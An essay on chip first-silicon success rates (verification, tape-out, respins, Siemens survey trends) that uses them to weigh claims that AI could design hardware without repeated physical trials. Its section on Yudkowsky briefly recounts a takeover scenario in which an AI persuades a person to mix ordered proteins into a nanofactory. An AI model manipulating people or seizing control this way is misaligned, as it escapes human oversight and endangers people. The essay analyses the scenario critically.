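# What chip first-pass success rates imply for AI-accelerated hardware iteration

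## What happens between a chip design and a working chip?

A chip design achieves first-pass success, also called first-silicon success, if its first manufactured version can go to production without a corrected version. Chip designers simulate more of their product before building it than almost any other engineers. Yet only 5% of the chip respondents in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, reported first-silicon success.

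First-pass success rates bear on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design hardware entirely on a computer and have it work when someone builds it. Chips look like a favourable case for that claim because so much of the work already happens in software. Following one digital chip from specification to production shows how much, and what engineers learn only from the finished chip.

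### Specification, RTL and functional verification

A project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run, how much power it can use and how it will connect to other hardware. Many teams then write an architectural model, a program that simulates the planned chip without all its detail. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) describes an AI chip whose engineers modelled how large language models would compute and communicate on it, and tuned the chip, network and software together long before any silicon existed.

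Next, designers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic. A digital chip consists of registers, which hold bits, and the logic between them. At every clock tick, the registers take on new values that the logic computed from the old ones. For example, a few lines of RTL might define a counter that goes up by one on each tick until a reset signal returns it to zero.

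Functional verification is checking that the RTL does what the specification requires. Simulation, the most common method, runs the RTL as a program on an ordinary computer. *GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulator turns the design into a graph, with a node for each register or piece of logic, and works out the nodes' values at each clock tick. An engineer can inspect every signal, which makes it easy to trace a bug to its cause.

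The drawback of simulation is that it is slow. Chen and colleagues timed Verilator, a widely used simulator, as simulated processors started up Linux. A small processor designed by an undergraduate, with about 10,000 nodes, ran at roughly 900,000 clock ticks per second. XiangShan, a large open-source processor with 6.2 million nodes, ran at roughly 900 ticks per second. At that rate, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation takes nearly 13 days. Chen and colleagues' own simulator was 7.34 times faster on the same task, but would still need almost two days.

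Emulation avoids this problem by running the RTL on special hardware that matches the design's behavior cycle by cycle. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual speed for large chips in the megahertz range. At 1 MHz, that same second takes about 17 minutes, so a team can start an operating system and run real software before the chip is made, although emulators are extremely expensive.

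An FPGA prototype does a similar job on off-the-shelf reprogrammable chips. Engineers can plug it into real peripherals, but they see far fewer of its internal signals when something goes wrong.

Formal verification checks a design without running it. Engineers write down a property, for instance that two units never write to the same memory address at once, and software tries to prove it for every state the design can reach. A successful proof rules out a whole class of bugs, provided its assumptions hold, whereas a simulation covers only the cases somebody tried. Proofs get harder as designs grow, because a block with *n* bits of register can have up to 2ⁿ states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Proof tools can reason about many states together, but Rahman and colleagues still judge the method rarely sufficient for a whole chip, though indispensable for selected parts.

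All the steps so far concern the chip's logic. Even an emulator or an FPGA prototype, though physical, contains none of the future chip's transistors. Testing the parts of the logic separately also doesn't guarantee that they work together. In *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education*, Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues (2026) describe a programme in which students at five European universities go through the main phases of industrial chip development. The students' FPGA prototypes exercise start-up, software and real peripherals, and Pezzarossa and colleagues conclude that successful simulation of each subsystem is "necessary but not sufficient". According to Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, even if a design passes emulation and formal proof, the product can still fail under real operating conditions.

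### Why designers can work with ones and zeros

A wire in a chip carries a continuous voltage, and a transistor is an imperfect physical device. Designers can mostly ignore this because digital circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, which an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls the digital abstraction. A gate (a small circuit that computes a simple function such as AND) that receives a slightly weak 1 still outputs a clean 1, so small disturbances die away instead of building up from gate to gate. In an analog circuit, such as the audio equaliser in MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023), the exact voltage is the signal.

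The standard-cell library links the ones and zeros to the physics. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a gate or a one-bit register, with a fixed layout. The foundry (the company that manufactures the chip) or a supplier works out each cell's behaviour once and publishes the results as tables. According to *Learning Library Cell Representations in Vector Space* (2025), a library contains each cell's logical function, delay, power use and dimensions, with the functional and electrical data in a standard file format called Liberty.

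In *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization*, Novkin and Amrouch (2026) characterised 71 cells for a 3-nanometre process by simulating individual transistors. This required 1,701 circuit descriptions, each simulated at every combination of seven input signal speeds and seven electrical loads, or about 83,000 combinations in all. The resulting tables let them estimate the timing and power of circuits of up to 104,286 cells without simulating individual transistors again. The largest circuit they simulated directly at transistor level was a divider with 5,270 transistors.

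The tables can be no more accurate than the transistor model used to compute them. The industry-standard model is a set of physical equations with hundreds of adjustable parameters, and foundries fit such models to measurements of real test transistors. Digital simulation therefore depends on measurements of silicon that already exists. *Cryogenic Recharacterization of a Commercial 22 nm FD-SOI Foundry Standard-Cell Library* (2026) recomputed the tables of a commercial library for use at very low temperatures. Delays in the new tables differed from direct transistor simulation by a median of about 0.065%. But the foundry had not qualified the low-temperature transistor models, so the agreement confirmed the calculation without showing whether real transistors would behave that way. A designer, human or AI, who leaves a well-measured process can no longer rely on the many past experiments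 behind it.

### Synthesis, layout and sign-off

Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. During layout, engineers and their tools decide where the large blocks go, place every cell and route the wires. Layout determines how long the wires are, and signals take longer to cross longer wires.

Static timing analysis checks the result. For every path from one register to the next, software adds up the delays and compares the sum with the clock period:

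*t*(register) + *t*(logic) + *t*(wires) + *t*(setup) ≤ *T*(clock)

Here *t*(register) is the time the first register takes to put out its value, and *t*(setup) is how long before the tick the second register needs a steady input. For a 700 MHz clock, *T* is about 1.4 nanoseconds. Engineers also check that no signal arrives too early. They repeat both checks for fast and slow transistors and for a range of temperatures and voltages, because they cannot predict exactly what the factory will produce.

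The remaining checks, which engineers call sign-off, concern the drawing itself. Design-rule checking compares the shapes with the foundry's rules on widths and spacings. Layout-versus-schematic checking confirms that the drawn wires match the netlist, and equivalence checking confirms that the logic still functions the same after conversion from RTL to gates. Pezzarossa and colleagues report that students at the Technical University of Denmark brought a 10 mm² chip through design-rule, layout and timing checks and submitted it for manufacture in May 2026. At that point, everything the students knew about the chip's speed, power and behaviour came from computation.

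### Tape-out, manufacture and bring-up

Tape-out is the release of the finished layout for manufacture. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) says that engineers can alter a chip design like software until tape-out, but cannot take anything back afterwards. The first step after tape-out is to turn the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates for printing the chip's layers. *Reap What You Sow* (Chang, Markov and Bertacco, 2008) lists 20 to 40 masks in a set. The most advanced processes now need more.

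The foundry then builds the chips on a silicon wafer, transistors first and metal wiring on top. It measures test structures along the way. When the chips are finished, it probes them on the wafer to get the first real figure for yield, the share of chips that work. An assembly plant cuts the wafer apart and mounts the good chips in packages.

Bring-up begins when the first packaged chips reach the laboratory. The university teams start with power, clock and reset, then test the debugging port, and then run software on each subsystem in turn, comparing measurements with predictions. The circuit board also has to be planned in advance, because their shared chip uses low-voltage connections and can't connect to standard 3.3-volt peripherals without voltage converters on the board.

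Until this stage, clock speed, power draw and heat have been estimates. *Basilisk* (2025) reports measured clock speeds for an open-source processor chip of 62 MHz at the nominal 1.2 volts and 102 MHz at best.

Chang and colleagues classify problems that surface after tape-out as functional, electrical or manufacturing. A functional problem, or bug escape, is a logic error that earlier checks missed. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2017) describes electrical bugs as subtle, often unrepeatable interactions between a design and its electrical state. A manufacturing problem shows up as poor yield.

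Finding the cause of a failure is harder on a chip than in simulation. Hu and Ash name limited observability, repeatability and controllability, meaning that engineers cannot look at every signal, cannot always reproduce the failure, and cannot put the chip into any state they like. But a 1 GHz chip gets through more clock ticks in half a minute than a simulation running at 900 ticks per second does in a year, so rare bugs have far more chances to appear.

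Qualification, which is also physical work, comes before volume production. Engineers stress samples with heat, voltage and time to establish that the product will last and meet its published limits. Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers, declared its RP2350 chip tolerant of 5-volt signals only after what its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes as an extensive qualification campaign, almost a year after the chip went on sale. Qualification can be necessary even when the design stays the same. Raspberry Pi qualified a second assembly plant for an older chip to meet demand, according to its *PCN 13* (2023).

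### Full and metal-only respins

Each pass of a design through manufacture is called a spin, and any pass after the first is a respin. If a fix involves the transistors, the company needs a full respin, with new masks for both the transistor and wiring layers. Hu and Ash estimate that repeating a complete tape-out costs upwards of $5 million to $7 million, depending on the process.

A metal-only respin is cheaper because the company keeps the transistor masks, which have the finest features and cost the most, and replaces only masks for the wiring. Repairing faulty logic often requires a gate that the original circuit lacks, so designers scatter unused spare cells over the layout in advance. Chang and colleagues give the example of a circuit that has an XOR gate where it should have a NAND. The new wiring disconnects the XOR and connects a spare NAND nearby. If the nearest spare is far away,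 the long wires slow the circuit down. Engineers can test some repairs on a single chip with a focused ion beam before they pay for masks, but the method is too slow for mass production.

Raspberry Pi revised the RP2350 by changing only its metal wiring layers. Those changes fixed a fault in the input and output connections, closed several security holes and even replaced the start-up program stored in the chip. Raspberry Pi left some other known faults in place because customers could work around them and fixing them would have meant implementing the whole design again.

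### What "it worked the first time" can mean

The weakest sense of first-pass success is that the first chips switch on and run software. Microsoft had AI models running on Maia 200 within days of receiving the first packaged part. That is impressive for a chip with over 140 billion transistors and suggests that the modelling beforehand was good, but Microsoft may still have had to revise the chip before production.

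A company may also be able to sell a chip with known faults, provided that customers can live with the workarounds. The RP2350 went on sale with a leakage fault that obliged some users to add external resistors, and Raspberry Pi sold more than half a million boards with the chip in its first year. (The version at launch bore the label A2, which suggests that it was not the first one made.)

In the strictest sense of first-pass success, the first silicon goes to production unchanged because nothing in it needs repair. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, came close to that. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) quotes the project's technical lead, Norm Jouppi, as saying that Google shipped the first silicon with "no bug fixes or mask changes". According to Google Cloud, the chip was running applications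 in data centres within 22 days of the first tested silicon. The design was deliberately simple, with control logic on less than 2% of the chip's area.

*IC/ASIC Verification Results Trends* explains that Siemens' survey series counts spins before production. A chip is therefore a failure if it runs software on its first day but then needs one wire corrected, and a success if its maker decides to sell it with its faults.

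## What is claimed about AI designing hardware without building and testing it?

Everyone in this debate accepts that somebody has to build the hardware in the end. The disagreement is over how many times an AI would have to build something, watch it fail and try again. If a project takes *N* rounds of building and testing, its total length is

*T* = *N* × (*t*(thinking) ÷ *s* + *t*(building and testing))

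where *s* is how many times faster than people the AI thinks. Some writers expect *N* to fall to one, so that the first version anybody builds is the finished product. Others expect *N* to shrink because an AI would learn more from each round. The most cautious claim leaves *N* alone and only raises *s*.

For example, suppose people need ten rounds to perfect a device, each taking two months of thinking and one month of building and testing. The project takes them 30 months. An AI that thinks almost instantly but needs the same ten rounds takes ten months, so faster thinking alone can speed up the project by at most a factor of three. If the AI needs only three rounds, it takes three months, and if it needs only one, it takes one month.

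### Building it once

The boldest claim is usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He starts by arguing that people get little out of the data they already have. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second to an Earth where Einsteins are common. About four million bits arrive in a month and a half, and another batch follows ten years later. Physicists work out that the batches are pictures of a universe with different physics, and they reconstruct much of that physics from the first few pictures. The senders are slow-witted aliens. Once humanity can communicate with them, it reads their scientific papers, orders protein-like molecules from their laboratories and soon has working nanomachines. The whole episode takes three alien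 days, or half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. In theory, each bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, so *n* bits can pick out one hypothesis from at most 2ⁿ equally likely ones. That limit is generous, since 40 bits would be enough to pick one from a trillion.

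That is an upper limit on what a bit can provide. As Yudkowsky also notes, a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A film of an apple contains evidence about gravity, but next to none about how transistors from a particular factory vary, which a chip designer has to know. Even the physicists in the story don't rely on thought alone. They have to make a major correction after the third batch of data, and they later learn from experiments that the aliens have done.

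Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) moves the scenario to Earth. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, and persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds nanomachines. Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, because critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could make such predictions. He also argues that training an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI that builds it must carry over skills from less expensive tasks. This argument describes what such an AI would need to be like but doesn't show that anyone can make one.

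AlphaFold 2 supports the argument only in part. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had already measured, so it shows that an AI can get more out of existing data than people did. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested that molecular nanotechnology would follow very soon if thinking alone could solve structure prediction. Six years after AlphaFold 2, molecular nanotechnology hasn't arrived, though Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could also do the rest of the engineering.

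He doesn't promise success at the first attempt. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, he imagines an AI takeover that looks incredibly fast to humans but consists of many parallel efforts, most of which fail, with long waits for the results of distant experiments.

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, comes closer to claiming that an AI could succeed the first time. Its author argues that practice is useful only for learning how an environment works. Someone who already knows the environment's structure and has a goal can work out what to do without practice. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing any games. The author concludes that a superintelligence could find its way in an entirely new field, such as nanotechnology, on the first try.

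Commenters objected that engineers have to learn the structure of the environment from experience. The author replied that engineers could get a rocket right first time after small-scale experiments, including some that don't involve rockets, although this would usually cost too much. Under this version of the claim, engineers would skip prototypes of the product but still experiment on its ingredients. Chip designers already work in much the same way when they rely on a foundry's cell library.

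### Learning more from each trial

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a weaker claim on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that even a civilisation of very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for experimental results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times faster.

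They then list ways that thinking can reduce the waiting. A good enough thinker may find the answer in old data, or come up with a faster test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards. It can build equipment that does experiments faster. It can also build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

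Chip designers already use some of these tricks. They scatter spare cells over a layout to prepare for several outcomes at once. An engineer who doesn't know which of eight circuits will work best could put all eight on one test chip and learn in one round what might otherwise take eight. But this only works for doubts the engineer already has. It also doesn't help much when one fault hides another. If a chip won't start up, for example, nobody can see a fault that would have appeared after an hour of running.

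The historical examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give vary in strength. General relativity is a good example of old data being enough. Careful thinkers could have accepted it before astronomers first tested it on new data, during the 1919 solar eclipse, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The Human Genome Project is a weaker example. People expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and better methods helped it finish two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, which is impressive, but the saving over the whole project was modest.

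Space probes are the closest of their examples to chips. A launch is so expensive that engineers spend a long time getting the probe exactly right, whereas software engineers produce something that doesn't quite work and then fix it. The number of trials a field uses therefore depends partly on the cost of each one.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how far the number of trials would fall. One commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* uses a pinball analogy to argue that an AI could manage with fewer experiments than people need, but would always need some. Nobody could master an unfamiliar table from a photograph, because worn bumpers and small irregularities change the ball's path. But filming the ball as it rolls over the whole surface from several directions would reveal most of what matters, without thousands of practice games.

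The essay's author replied that the laws of physics differ from a pinball table because almost everything people observe contains some evidence about those laws. A chip project depends on both kinds of fact. The physics of silicon is the same everywhere and has an enormous literature, but the quirks of a new manufacturing process are more like a pinball table's worn bumpers.

### Thinking faster between the same trials

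Some people accept that an AI would need plenty of trial and error but expect it to get through the trials faster. For example, a commenter on *Contra EY* (2022), a LessWrong essay that criticises *AGI Ruin*, expects an AI with human cooperation to do research significantly faster than humans do.

Yudkowsky judges how much a field would gain from faster thinking by whether its equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers, rather than equipment, limit the work. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of telescope and accelerator time, so thinking twice as fast might not help them much. Chip development is mixed by this test, since many designers go home at night but the factories run around the clock.

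Yudkowsky answers people who expect a permanent bottleneck by arguing that if slow equipment became the limit, investors would have a strong reason to pay for faster equipment. But he adds that new instruments take longer to build than new algorithms take to write, so waiting for them might slow an otherwise explosive improvement.

He himself gives new chips as an example of a slow investment. He expects an AI to improve its algorithms and spread onto existing computers before it waits for another generation of chips from "Intel-style factories". He thinks it would wait for those chips only if every other kind of self-improvement had stalled. If he is right, respins could delay better chips much more than they delay better AI.

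### Does knowledge have to come from the world?

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that AI has its effects when people turn new methods into applications and put them to use, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, co-written with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra restates the part of this argument most relevant to hardware. A self-driving car has to run into real failures before it can learn from them, so its developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

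In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan contrasts chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, with medical research, where they are limited by knowledge nobody has yet. Thinking faster doesn't reveal the result of a drug trial that hasn't happened. Narayanan holds that most tasks aren't like chess. Chip design is partly like chess, because placing millions of cells is a huge search problem, but somebody still has to measure how a new transistor behaves.

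Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that an AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because many of them lie outside it. This seems right, but an external limit can still be one that slows the AI only a little. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that experiments take time, but the two sides disagree about how much, and no figure for hardware follows from the general argument about speed limits.

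*Contra EY* predicts, based on the history of new technologies, that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Messenger-RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first synthesis to mass manufacture. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but by then engineers had decades of experience with aircraft.

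A commenter replied that these intervals overstate how long the trial and error took, because they include long periods when few people were working on the problem or the necessary materials didn't exist. The essay's distinction between new and established technologies is more useful than its 30-year figure. By that distinction, an ordinary new chip counts as established technology, like the P-80, while a nanofactory counts as new, like the first aeroplane.

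### Does simulation itself set the pace?

In an older exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that each generation of chips needs long, complex simulations on the previous generation's computers, no matter how intelligent the designers are. Even a very intelligent AI would then have to wait for its simulations, as a programmer waits for code to compile.

A critic replied that this would still allow a large speed-up. If each year of progress in chips requires one month of computer time, an AI that made the human work instantaneous would speed progress up twelvefold. The critic also doubted that simulation had ever limited the pace of progress. Chips had kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising exponentially, so the simulations must have been able to run in parallel, and Intel could have got ahead of schedule by buying more computers.

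The defender answered that companies buy only as much computing as they need to stay on schedule. If an engineer spends perhaps 30% of the time waiting for simulations, shortening the wait isn't worth a huge expense. The simulations also grow as chips do. A computer from 1980 would have needed months or years to simulate a processor from 2012.

The critic's argument is stronger. Even with the defender's figure of 30%, instant thinking would make the engineer more than three times as fast. Intelligence can also shorten the simulations, as Chen and colleagues did with their faster simulator. But the twelvefold figure leaves out manufacture and testing. If those took another two months of the year, the speed-up would be only fourfold.

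### Arguing from chips to other hardware

Chips are a good test of all these claims because engineers can simulate them so well. Even with that simulation, the first-silicon success rate in Siemens' survey was only 5%. A sceptic can argue that, because engineers have poorer models of most other hardware, an AI that designs new robots or nanomachines will need even more rounds of building and testing.

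The conclusion depends on three further premises. The first is that chips fail because of problems that simulation couldn't have revealed, not because teams stopped checking at the deadline. The second is that a superhuman designer would be prone to the same failures. The third is that other hardware is at least as easy to get wrong as chips, which isn't obvious, since few machines have anywhere near as many parts as a large chip.

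A low success rate can result from only a few serious errors per design. If these errors are independent of each other and average *m* per design, the chance that a design has none is e⁻ᵐ. On that assumption, a success rate of 5% corresponds to an *m* of about 3, meaning that human teams get nearly everything right but leave around three mistakes bad enough to require a respin. To reach a success rate of 95%, an AI would have to cut the average to about 0.05 by preventing roughly 98% of the mistakes that human teams still miss.

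A proponent of AI-designed hardware can instead use the same record to argue that AI could eliminate most prototypes of other hardware. Chips usually reach production in a few spins, while engineers in many other fields build many prototypes. The proponent attributes this difference to simulation, and expects an AI that modelled other hardware equally well to have the same effect.

This argument also relies on premises that could be false. Chip designers may use few spins mainly because each one is so expensive, as with space probes. Other hardware may also be impossible to model as well as chips, since digital circuits are designed to suppress small disturbances, which air flowing over a wing does not do.

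More computing power doesn't easily solve this. The commenter who brought up pinball points out that the computation needed to simulate interacting electrons grows exponentially with the size of the system, so it is often cheaper to build the apparatus and test it. Chip designers avoid the problem by using their fitted transistor models.

A commenter on *Contra EY* suggests that an AI could avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict and build its designs from a larger number of simple, predictable pieces, as chip designers do with standard cells. This could well work, but it would keep the AI close to what people have already measured and might rule out the best designs.

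### What evidence would count?

Many forecasts do not address how hard a particular technology is to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs will get much better very quickly once they automate AI research, but says that almost nobody has worked out what they would then have to do to build such technologies. It proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI and estimate how long development would take. The one public example it knows of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

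Such calculations can be right long before anyone builds the hardware. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make the point. The examples also show only that a design is possible, not how many rockets will fail before one works.

If an AI can get hardware right in one go, its chips should work first time far more often than human-designed chips of similar complexity. Success on a new manufacturing process would be stronger evidence than success on a mature one, where the AI can use years of other people's measurements. Failures would count against the claim if engineers traced them to physical effects that no existing data could have revealed. Ordinary logic errors would count for less, because a more careful designer could have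 found them before tape-out.

The number of spins per product is more relevant than first-spin success to the claim that an AI would need fewer trials. That number should fall as the AI tools improve. But a company with better tools may attempt a harder chip or set an earlier deadline, so the number of spins could stay the same even if the tools were much better. A fair comparison would have to hold difficulty and schedule constant.

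The claim about faster thinking is the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on how a project's time divides between design and physical work. Instant thinking could make a project four times as fast if manufacture and testing take a quarter of the schedule, but only a third faster if they take three quarters.

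## How often do chips work the first time?

The main source on how many spins chips need is a survey that the Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens EDA, the part of Siemens that sells chip-design software. It has run every two or three years since 2007 and is modeled on two studies by Collett International Research from 2002 and 2004. The survey's author is Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification. Some respondents work on designs that go to a factory, labeled IC/ASIC projects in the survey. The others work on FPGA designs, which have no spins because they need no manufacturing.

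The slides for Foster (2020), *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, use "first-silicon success" to mean one spin before production. The rate of first-silicon success hardly changed for years. Siemens EDA (2016) put it at a little over 30%, and Foster, in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, put it at about 32%. In 2022 it fell to about 24%, which Siemens EDA's blog post on that year's results, *Part 12*, described as the lowest value in twenty years, and the next two surveys each set a new low.

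| Survey | First-silicon success | Participants (chips and FPGAs) | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | just over 30% | 1,738 | industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | 1,492 | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 980 | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 597 | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 | sample provider |

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, 320 working on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGA projects. The 5% is therefore about 16 of the IC/ASIC participants.

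### How many spins do chips take?

The share of first-time successes doesn't reveal how many spins the other projects needed. For 2026, the public summaries give a figure only for the first bar, and Siemens adds that the overwhelming majority of respondents reported multiple spins. That is enough to put a lower limit on the average. If 5% of projects took one spin and the other 95% took exactly two, the average would be

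0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.95 spins

The same calculation for 2020 gives 1.68. The share of first-time successes fell by more than four-fifths between those surveys, but the lowest possible average rose by only about a sixth. The average matters more for the speed of hardware development.

The true averages must be higher, because some projects take three spins or more. In the trade article *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* (Semiconductor Engineering), Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which also sells chip-design software, said of the 2024 survey that 50% "do a second round". Since about 86% of projects needed a second spin, he probably meant that half finished on the second. In that case, about 36% needed at least three, and the average was at least 2.2. If half of projects also finished on the second spin in 2026, the average was at least 2.4. These figures depend on one loosely worded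 remark, but an average of between two and three spins seems a reasonable working assumption.

An average in that range would mean that a chip's chances of success improve greatly after its first spin. If every spin had the same 5% chance of success, projects would need 20 spins on average. Schirrmeister mentions large chipmakers that plan for as many as four respins, or five spins in total, which is a lot by the industry's standards. Later spins succeed more often because engineers start from a chip that mostly works and can find its faults in the laboratory.

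Later spins may have become harder to get right before first spins did. In 2016, when first-silicon success was still steady, Siemens EDA noted that second-silicon success was declining.

The bars don't distinguish metal-only respins from full ones. A company that always intended its first silicon as a trial version also counts as having needed a respin.

### The change of method in 2024

Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the organisers found participants through industry lists, including the membership of Verification Academy, Siemens' own training site for verification engineers. In 2024 they switched to a sample provider, a company that supplies survey participants, and set criteria to confirm that each participant had relevant experience. They did not change the wording of the recurring questions.

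The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who could well give different answers about the same chips. Someone in charge of a product may remember a respin for a power problem that an engineer who verified one block of logic never dealt with. Siemens EDA therefore advises against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent, and considers comparisons within each period more reliable.

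By that standard, the fall from 24% to 14.4% is the least reliable part of the decline. The falls from 32% to 24% and from 14.4% to 5% were each measured with a single method, and together they account for about 17 of the 27 percentage points lost since 2020. The change in participants could explain some or all of the other 10.

Siemens was less careful in a paper promoting its verification products. *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* cites the drop in first-pass success from 32% in 2020 to 14% in 2024 as a sign that something fundamental had changed.

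The timing of the method change is also somewhat uncertain. The 2024 edition of Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says that the organisers drew that year's participants from several industry lists, in almost the same words used for 2022. The methodology paper is probably right, because it was written to explain the change, and the 2024 passage may be left over from the previous edition. But if the 2024 report is correct, the break comes between 2024 and 2026, and the fall to 5% is the one that needs caution.

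### How precise is the 5%?

If the 320 chip respondents were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 320) ≈ 0.024

where *p* is the share reporting success and *n* is the number of respondents. That is 2.4 percentage points either way, or a range of 2.6% to 7.4%. This formula is slightly inaccurate for small percentages. A better one, the Wilson score interval (no connection with the research group), gives about 3% to 8%. If serious errors are independent of each other, as in the earlier calculation, this range corresponds to an average of between 2.5 and 3.5 serious errors per design.

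Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the fall since 2024. If about 300 of that year's 597 participants worked on chips, the 9.4-point fall is about four times its standard error, and even twice the standard error would be unusual. If only 150 people had answered the question in 2024, the fall would still be three times its standard error.

Missing answers could still have distorted the 2024 result if people with successful chips were more willing to answer. Siemens EDA says unusually many participants skipped certain questions that year, whereas in 2026 most questions were skipped by 5% of participants or fewer, and none by much more than 10%. But an extreme number of people would have to have skipped the question to account for the whole fall. Suppose the true share in 2024 was already 5%, or 15 people out of 300. For the survey to show 14.4%, all 15 would have had to answer while nearly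 two-thirds of the 300 skipped the question.

Several people from one project may also have taken part. If every project had two respondents who gave the same answer, the survey would cover only 160 projects and the margin would grow to 3.4 points.

A survey of engineers also gives large projects more weight, because they employ more people. Foster's 2020 slides show that designs with fewer than a million gates averaged about 10 design and verification engineers at their peak, while designs with more than 80 million gates averaged about 34. A random sample of engineers would include about 3.4 times as many people from a typical large project as from a typical small one. If, for example, half of projects were small and had a 20% success rate, and half were large and had a 2% success rate, 11% of all projects would succeed, but only about 6% of engineers would report a success.

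For 2026, Siemens EDA says that 5% of IC/ASIC *participants* reported first-silicon success, whereas it described earlier results as shares of projects. If large designs fail more often, the share of all chip projects that succeed the first time could therefore be noticeably higher than 5%.

### Is the sample typical of the industry?

An especially large number of participants in the 2026 survey worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. These chips are among the most complex, and they matter most for AI progress. A low success rate among them may not apply to simple sensor chips.

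In 2020, 68% of IC/ASIC projects had at least one embedded processor, compared with 97% in 2026. This shift can't plausibly explain the whole decline by itself. For it to lower the success rate from 32% to 5% with no change in either group's rate, about 95% of the chips without processors and only about 2% of the chips with them would have had to succeed in 2020. But the new participants' chips probably differ in other ways too, so the change in the mix could still explain part of the fall.

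The regional mix also varies from survey to survey. North America's share of participants dropped from 32% in 2018 to 21% in 2020. Foster wondered whether the pandemic had kept people from answering or stricter spam filters had caught the invitations. The spin results still stayed flat, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on region. In 2024, North America was back at 31% and India had 11%, less than half its 2020 share, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*.

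Another result better shows how far off the survey can be. The share of IC/ASIC projects that reported working under a safety standard, such as those for cars or aircraft, fell from 59% in 2018 to 42% in 2020. Foster suspected that the 2018 figure was an anomaly, although a shrinking car industry and the regional shift might also have contributed. Both surveys had more than 1,200 participants, and the stated margin of error in 2020 was 3 points. This unexplained 17-point drop is larger than the entire fall in first-silicon success from 2024 to 2026.

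The FPGA results fell too. In 2024, 13% of FPGA projects let no serious bug escape into production, and in 2026 only 2% of the FPGA participants who answered reported that. Since these are different people working on different products, the similar fall makes a fluke among the 320 chip respondents less likely. But the same sample provider recruited both groups, so any change in the kind of people it found would affect both.

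Siemens also benefits from bad news about verification, because it sells verification tools. The alarmed words in the headline of Flaherty's report on the 2024 result, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, came from a Siemens executive who was presenting new ones. Siemens EDA does leave its account team's customer list out of the sample, and an outside firm conducts the survey. The commercial interest also can't easily explain the decline, because Siemens and Mentor Graphics, the company it bought, had the same interest during all the years when the figure stayed near 30%.

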